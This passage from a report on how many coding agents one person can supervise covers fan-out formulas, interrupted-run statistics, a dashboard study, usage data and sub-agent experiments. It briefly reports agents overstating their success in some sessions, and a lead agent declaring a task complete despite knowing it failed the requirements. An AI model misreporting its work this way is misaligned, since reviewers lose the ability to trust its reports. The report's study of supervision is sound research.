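The following procedure adapts the robot methods to coding agents. The first step is to choose a kind of task and a quality threshold before looking at the data. Two people can apply a threshold such as "passes the tests, and a second reviewer would ask for no major changes" in the same way, but "works" is too vague for that.

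Next, the team logs both the agent's activity and the person's. In this invented log, the agent finishes one task with one question along the way:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developer starts writing the task |
| 2 | Developer sends it and the agent starts |
| 8 | Agent stops to ask which file format to use |
| 11 | Developer notices the question |
| 12 | Developer answers and the agent continues |
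| 18 | Agent reports that it has finished |
| 25 | Developer opens the changes |
| 30 | Developer accepts them |

The agent ran for 12 minutes in two stretches of six. The developer spent three minutes on instructions and five on review, and the agent waited for ten minutes. Applied to the totals for the whole task, the basic formula gives a fan-out of (12 + 8) / 8, or 2.5.

An ordinary log would record only messages, so the last 12 minutes would appear as one gap. Zhu and colleagues measured such gaps before the person's next message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because some people had gone to lunch or home. If a designer used that mean as interaction time, fan-out would be only 1.1, even with the mean run of 4.3 minutes as neglect time.

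The team therefore has to time the person's work directly. Software can record which window is in front and when the person types or scrolls, but these records don't distinguish reading from daydreaming. Developers can also press a button at the start and end of each review. A secondary task, as in the robot experiments, would measure how much spare attention they have.

An estimate of interaction time should also count the time other people spend on an agent's output. In a survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. If a developer passes on an agent's work without checking it, their own interaction time looks short because a colleague does the review.

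Each run then needs two entries, one for how it visibly ended and one for any error found later. The agent's own report isn't enough for the second entry. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents had oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The team can have a second person review a random sample of accepted work, and can check a few weeks later whether anyone had to repair it. When they find an unacceptable error, they trace it back through the log to the action that caused it, and neglect time ends there. If they can't find that action, they know only that the error happened sometime during the run.

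### What to do with interrupted runs

A run that a person interrupts after six minutes might have lasted another minute or another hour. Counting it as a six-minute neglect time makes the average too low. Leaving it out also distorts the average, because people have more time to interrupt a long run.

Survival analysis accounts for runs that were interrupted before they stopped on their own. Medical researchers use it for patients who leave a study early. An interrupted run counts as still going until the interruption, then drops out of the calculation. Each time a run stops on its own, the method multiplies the estimated share of runs still going by the fraction of runs under observation that continued past that point.

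Suppose a team has six runs. Four ended on their own after 4, 8, 12 and 20 minutes, and the developer interrupted the other two after 6 and 10 minutes.

| Natural stop (min) | Runs in progress just before | Estimated share still going afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 8 | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 12 | 2 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 0% |

The average neglect time is the area under this falling curve, 12.3 minutes. Treating the interruptions as natural stops would give 10 minutes, and leaving out the interrupted runs would give 11.

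The method assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued like the others still in progress. That is wrong if people interrupt agents because the agents are failing. Suppose the developer stopped those two runs after seeing that the agent had gone wrong at minutes 3 and 5. The true average is 8.7 minutes, and the estimate of 12.3 is over 40% too high. With eight minutes of interaction, fan-out would be 2.1 instead of 2.5.

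Anthropic's data suggest that this bias is common. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude Code was slow, hanging or doing too much. Interrupting slow runs can bias the estimate the other way, because a slow run that is otherwise going well would have lasted longer than most.

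Teams should therefore record why each interruption happened. If the person stepped in because of an error, neglect time ended when the error occurred, so the observation is complete. If the person left for a meeting, the observation is incomplete. When the reason is unclear, the team can let a copy of the interrupted agent continue in an isolated environment and see what happens, which is much easier with software than with a robot. The team can also avoid the problem by setting the time of each check at random, much as Crandall and colleagues did when they locked people out of their robots.

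### The review-time ceiling

In the invented log, 12 minutes of running required three minutes of instruction and five of review. Suppose better agents can take on larger tasks and run for longer. The effect on fan-out depends on what happens to the review:

| Running time (min) | Fan-out if review stays at 5 min | Fan-out if review grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
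| 48 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 96 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.4 |

If R is the running time, I is the instruction time and k is the minutes of review for each minute of running, then:

FO = 1 + R / (I + kR)

As the running time R grows, instruction time matters less, and fan-out approaches 1 + 1/k, where k is the minutes of review needed per minute of running. Here k is 5/12, so the limit is 3.4. The limit would be 2 if each minute of running needed a full minute of review, and 11 if it needed only six seconds.

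It is unclear whether review time grows in proportion to the length of a run, because usage logs don't separate review from absence. In Anthropic's expertise study, instructions from novices led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while those from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Text grew faster than the number of actions, which suggests that longer runs leave more to read. But some runs are long because tool calls are slow. In the TraceLab data, tool calls of over a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. An hour spent waiting for tests doesn't add anything to review, so a designer should also measure how review time varies with the size of the change.

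Corrections lower fan-out further. Suppose half of all reviews end in a correction that takes two minutes to write, followed by a four-minute run and another five-minute review. The average task then takes 16 minutes of agent running time and 15 minutes of the developer's time, so fan-out drops from 2.5 to about 2.1. The developer can finish four tasks an hour instead of seven and a half.

Fan-out also understates the benefit of longer runs. With 12-minute runs, a fully occupied developer completes 7.5 tasks an hour. If tasks double in size and review time doubles too, each takes 13 minutes of the developer's time, so the developer completes 4.6 an hour, equivalent to 9.2 of the original tasks. Fan-out rises by only 14%, but output rises by 23% because the developer writes fewer instructions. Even with no instructions to write, five minutes of review per original task would limit output to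 12 of those tasks an hour.

A better overview of the agents doesn't necessarily make review faster. The 16 developers who tried Long and colleagues' dashboard noticed much more reliably when an agent had finished or needed them, but nine said it made no difference to how easily they could verify the output. The experiment didn't require them to review code, so it can't show how long a proper check would have taken.

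People can also raise fan-out by skimming, but they will miss more errors, so comparisons have to use the same quality threshold. Automatic tests are a safer way to save time if they catch the errors that matter. Software is unusually easy to test, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. In those fields, k could be much higher, so an agent that runs for just as long could have a much lower fan-out.

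## How many software agents do people supervise, and what limits them?

Most people who use coding agents run one at a time. Experienced developers who run several usually have about three going at once, and the most they have ever run at once is usually between three and eight. They say the hard part is keeping track, because they miss agents' questions, forget what they asked for and have to untangle conflicting changes. Some people start far more agents, but the counts published in 2026 are of agents running and don't show how much of the work anyone has checked and accepted.

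### Three sessions at a time

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in June 2026. All of them worked in one research organisation at Microsoft, and half were research interns. Each had run parallel sessions at least ten times, so their habits are those of early adopters.

Eight of the 14 developers said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most worked with two to four. The most they had ever run ranged from three to eight. One developer also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, the developers spent 49% of their coding time with one agent and 45% with several.

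The developers usually opened another session because they were waiting for the first. This waiting time corresponds to free time in the robot models, and extra agents soon use it up. A developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) likewise calls human decision load the binding constraint on parallel work, and compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once.

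Eleven developers divided the work before they started so that no two agents would change the same files. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Seven kept text files of decisions and results because they couldn't remember what they had told each agent.

They also improvised ways to display their sessions. Ten arranged their windows so that they could check every session at a glance, though those who split one screen between several sessions easily missed details. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between agents. With either arrangement, people often missed updates while looking elsewhere.

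### Testing a planner and a dashboard

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support these habits. It has three parts:

- A planner reads the tasks and the code, warns when two tasks would change the same file or one depends on another, and proposes which agent should do what.
- A logger records each session and writes short summaries of it.
- A dashboard shows a card for each task. The card blinks if the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet. If the agent reports that it has finished, the card asks the developer to check the result.

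The developer still answers questions and inspects work in the agent's own window. Claude Code has a similar overview screen for starting and monitoring many background sessions. The handbook describes it as a research preview.

In August 2026, Long and colleagues had 16 developers from one company try ParallelPilot. Fifteen rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes for a dating app and 20 for a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. With Copilot alone, they could still open several sessions and make plans. The researchers varied the order of the apps and set-ups.

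Each app came with six tickets, or small programming jobs. Two changed the same file, two were independent, and one of the remaining two depended on the other. One of the six also required a product decision, so an agent might need to ask the developer what to do.

| Average per person | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
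| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and people ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. The last two differences were not statistically significant.

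Much of the 63% probably came from people who struggled without the tool. Those who finished all six tickets both times took 22% less time with ParallelPilot, which is about 28% more tickets per minute. The extra agent may also be weak evidence of how many agents people can supervise, since ParallelPilot proposes three by default.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show which part helped. Planning may have mattered more than monitoring. People who reported larger improvements in planning and dividing the work also had larger gains in throughput. Larger improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not clearly with completing more tickets. These correlations are only suggestive because the experiment had just 16 participants.

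Several participants said they did not feel more in control with the dashboard because checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. One felt they were "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Operators in Crandall and colleagues' robot experiment had a similar problem when software chose the next robot for them. In both cases, the software saved effort that had also helped people keep up with the details.

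The sessions were short, so participants had little time to forget anything, and supervising agents for a full working day might be harder. Participants also didn't have to review code or merge changes. Long and colleagues checked that the code contained the changes for each completed ticket, but did not test how well participants had verified those changes. The throughput figures therefore cover only implementing tickets and leave out the further work needed to make the code ready to use.

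### The same limits in the robot models

Before the experiment, the 16 participants described the problems they already had with parallel sessions. Most of these problems have a counterpart in the robot models:

| Problem | Participants reporting it | Counterpart in the robot models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing changes in an agent's status | 11 | Wait time due to lost situation awareness |
| Struggling to recall what had already been done | 11 | Context recovery, a part of interaction time |
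| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 | Coordination demand |
| Difficulty reconstructing an agent's decisions | 15 | None |

As with alarms for robots, a dashboard helps if the developer hasn't noticed an agent's question, but not if they are busy with another agent.

Robot operators could often recover the context from a map, but a developer may have to read a conversation, a plan and several files.

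Conflicting edits break the assumption that agents are independent. The closest robot example is the pair pushing a box, but that operator could see the box begin to turn. Two software agents can work for an hour before anyone discovers that their changes conflict. Giving each agent its own copy of the code prevents them from overwriting each other's files, but someone still has to combine the results.

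Reviewing a software agent's work has no real counterpart in robot supervision, because the four parts of a robot interaction do not include judging finished work. A developer has to work out why the agent made its choices and decide whether the result is acceptable. The fan-out formula is still usable if review counts as interaction time, but the robot experiments do not show how long review takes or whether people do it worse with more agents.

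### How many agents usage data show

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of these, 69% said their current workflows used a single agent, 17% several specialised agents, and 16% overlapping or coordinated ones.

Usage logs show a similar pattern outside the AI companies. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the maximum number of Codex agents each user ran at once during a week in June. They counted two agents as concurrent if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

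| Users | Never more than one agent | Five or more at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 63.9% | – |
| Organisations | 67.4% | – |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 28.6% |

Most outside users who ran agents in parallel ran at most two at once. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, know the tools well and share techniques, so Johnston and colleagues treat their usage as a sign of how people may use agents when there are few obstacles.

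Fan-out, however, is an average over time, so a peak doesn't measure it. Five agents that overlap for a minute produce the same peak as five that run all afternoon. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, which is an average of about 0.3 agents over an eight-hour day. At the 99th percentile, employees had about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running day and night.

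OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Those 24.8 agent-hours could be about three agents running throughout each researcher's working day or about one running around the clock. Supervision differs between the two cases because an agent that gets stuck at midnight has to wait until morning. OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but this count includes sub-agents that other agents started, so one instruction from a person could add several agents to the count.

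Parallel work also makes a person's time harder to measure. In an update on its study of developer productivity, METR (2026) called its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who use several agents concurrently. If someone supervises three agents on separate tasks for an hour, recording an hour for each task would count three hours instead of one.

In a separate analysis of its own staff's sessions, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person typed a message in it, no matter how many sessions were active. This avoids the triple counting, but it leaves out any window the person spent reading without typing, so it can miss long reviews.

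### Agents launched and work accepted

Starting an agent takes much less time than accepting its work. For example, the coding task in the earlier log needed three minutes of instruction, 12 minutes of running and five minutes of review. The table is a new calculation for a developer who is always busy and gives instructions before reviewing anything.

| Tasks launched per hour | Agents running on average | Tasks reviewed per hour | Unreviewed tasks added per hour |
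|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

The developer with four agents running looks the most productive in a usage log but hasn't finished anything. Launching more tasks than one can review creates a backlog and takes time away from reviewing, so less work gets accepted. The only ways to avoid this are to launch fewer tasks, review faster or skip some reviews.

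Records of submitted work have the same weakness. A pull request is a set of changes proposed to a project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in 2,807 projects. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project, although only 40% of projects had any such overlap. The overlap doesn't show that one person was supervising all the pending work, because the pull requests may have come from different people, and one that stays open for a week may get only five minutes of anyone's attention.

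Reports of higher output therefore need careful reading. Long and colleagues cite a case study in which one developer with four agents finished projects in half the time needed to do the tasks one by one. Even if this result is accurate, four agents only doubled the speed. They also cite the software company Cursor, which reported that a customer had doubled its weekly pull requests with parallel agents. Cursor sells those agents, and the customer would have doubled its useful work only if people accepted the same share of pull requests and didn't have to repair more afterwards. Research by Demirer and colleagues, which Johnston and colleagues cite, suggests that large gains on individual tasks carry over only partly to finished software, because later steps still depend on people.

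Longer tasks don't necessarily free people from supervision either. OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Long and colleagues also cite a six-week trial with three research agents running at once, in which people reported "overwhelming information" that they could not manage.

### Does a lead agent raise the limit?

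A person can also instruct one lead agent, which divides the job among sub-agents and combines their results. As with a group command for robots, one instruction can set dozens of agents to work. Claude Code's batch command, for example, splits a change into 5 to 30 units and gives each to a sub-agent with its own copy of the code.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested whether coding agents get more done when they can use sub-agents. They gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and the Chinese agent Kimi Code, and ran each task once with sub-agents allowed and once without. One set of tasks involved fixing single problems in existing software. The other four sets required writing much more code, for example to rebuild a whole program.

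The lead agents often used many sub-agents. On the hardest tasks in LoopsBench, the test set with the largest jobs, Kimi Code had an average peak of 37 sub-agents running at once, and Claude Code had 25. But the average running time was longer with sub-agents than without them in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and test set. Overall, the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens when they had sub-agents.

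The results depended on the size of the job. When the agents could use sub-agents on the single-problem fixes, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59%, Kimi Code's fell from 77% to 59%, and Codex's stayed at 71%. On LoopsBench, Claude Code solved six of the 28 tasks with sub-agents, up from two without them, while Codex improved slightly and Kimi Code solved the same number. Each agent attempted each task only once in each mode, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

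### Busy sub-agents and a stalled job

Sub-agents can only speed up work that the lead agent can divide. Suppose a 40-minute job includes 20 minutes of steps that one agent has to do in order, and 20 minutes of work that sub-agents can share equally. With 20 sub-agents, the job takes 21 minutes. Using 40 saves only another 30 seconds.

Li and colleagues describe cases where the lead agent split the wrong part of the task among its sub-agents. In one, Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights text in log files. It set 17 sub-agents to investigate how the program behaved but gave none of them any code to write. The lead agent waited for their reports, began to plan the code and ran out of time. The result passed none of the 785 tests.

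In another case, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. This time it divided the programming, assigning 22 commands to 20 sub-agents after 17.5 minutes, then waited for all of them to finish. It had assumed that they could work for two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline, and the lead agent never combined or tested the work. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

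Many of the lead agents' failures resemble those of human supervisors. Li and colleagues examined all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were allowed and found coordination problems in 650. Uncoordinated changes to the same or related files made up 27% of the problems. In another 19%, the lead agent started so many sub-agents that they used up the time or other resources needed for the main job. One lead agent had finished and checked a program, then began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent it no longer needed and ran out of time before it could report.

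Sub-agents helped when their work was separate and the lead agent used it. When Kimi Code rebuilt a program that extracts text from web pages, its lead agent wrote the central algorithm and eight sub-agents handled the remaining files and checks. This cut the time from about 12 minutes to under eight, and both versions passed every test. In other cases, sub-agents tried alternative solutions or found mistakes in the lead agent's work. Xu Yang and colleagues, whom Long and colleagues cite, found that tools that were better at identifying dependencies between tasks made parallel coding 2.1 times as fast. Dividing the work well seems to matter more than the number of sub-agents.

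### What the person still has to do

Li and colleagues did not measure human supervision, so their study can't show directly whether one person could manage more work through lead agents. A lead agent should save the person some time giving instructions and tracking separate sessions. It can also answer some sub-agent questions that would otherwise go to the person. But the person still has to review the combined result, and a lead agent's report isn't always reliable. In one run, the lead agent declared the task complete even though it had information showing that its program departed from the requirements.

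A lead agent can raise fan-out while reducing useful work. On the single-problem fixes, Claude Code ran for an average of 17.5 minutes alone and 27.8 minutes when it could use sub-agents. If each task also took eight minutes of a person's time, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 3.2 without sub-agents and 4.5 with them. But the number of tasks solved per hour of the person's attention would fall from about 6.2 to 4.4. As with the slow robots, the person can supervise more agents only because each one takes longer.

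On LoopsBench, Claude Code also took longer with sub-agents (91.5 minutes instead of 74.8), but it solved more tasks. A lead agent could therefore make better use of a person's time on large jobs, if the extra code doesn't take too long to review. Counting its 25 sub-agents as 25 supervised agents would greatly overstate the gain, because the person gives one set of instructions and accepts or rejects one result.
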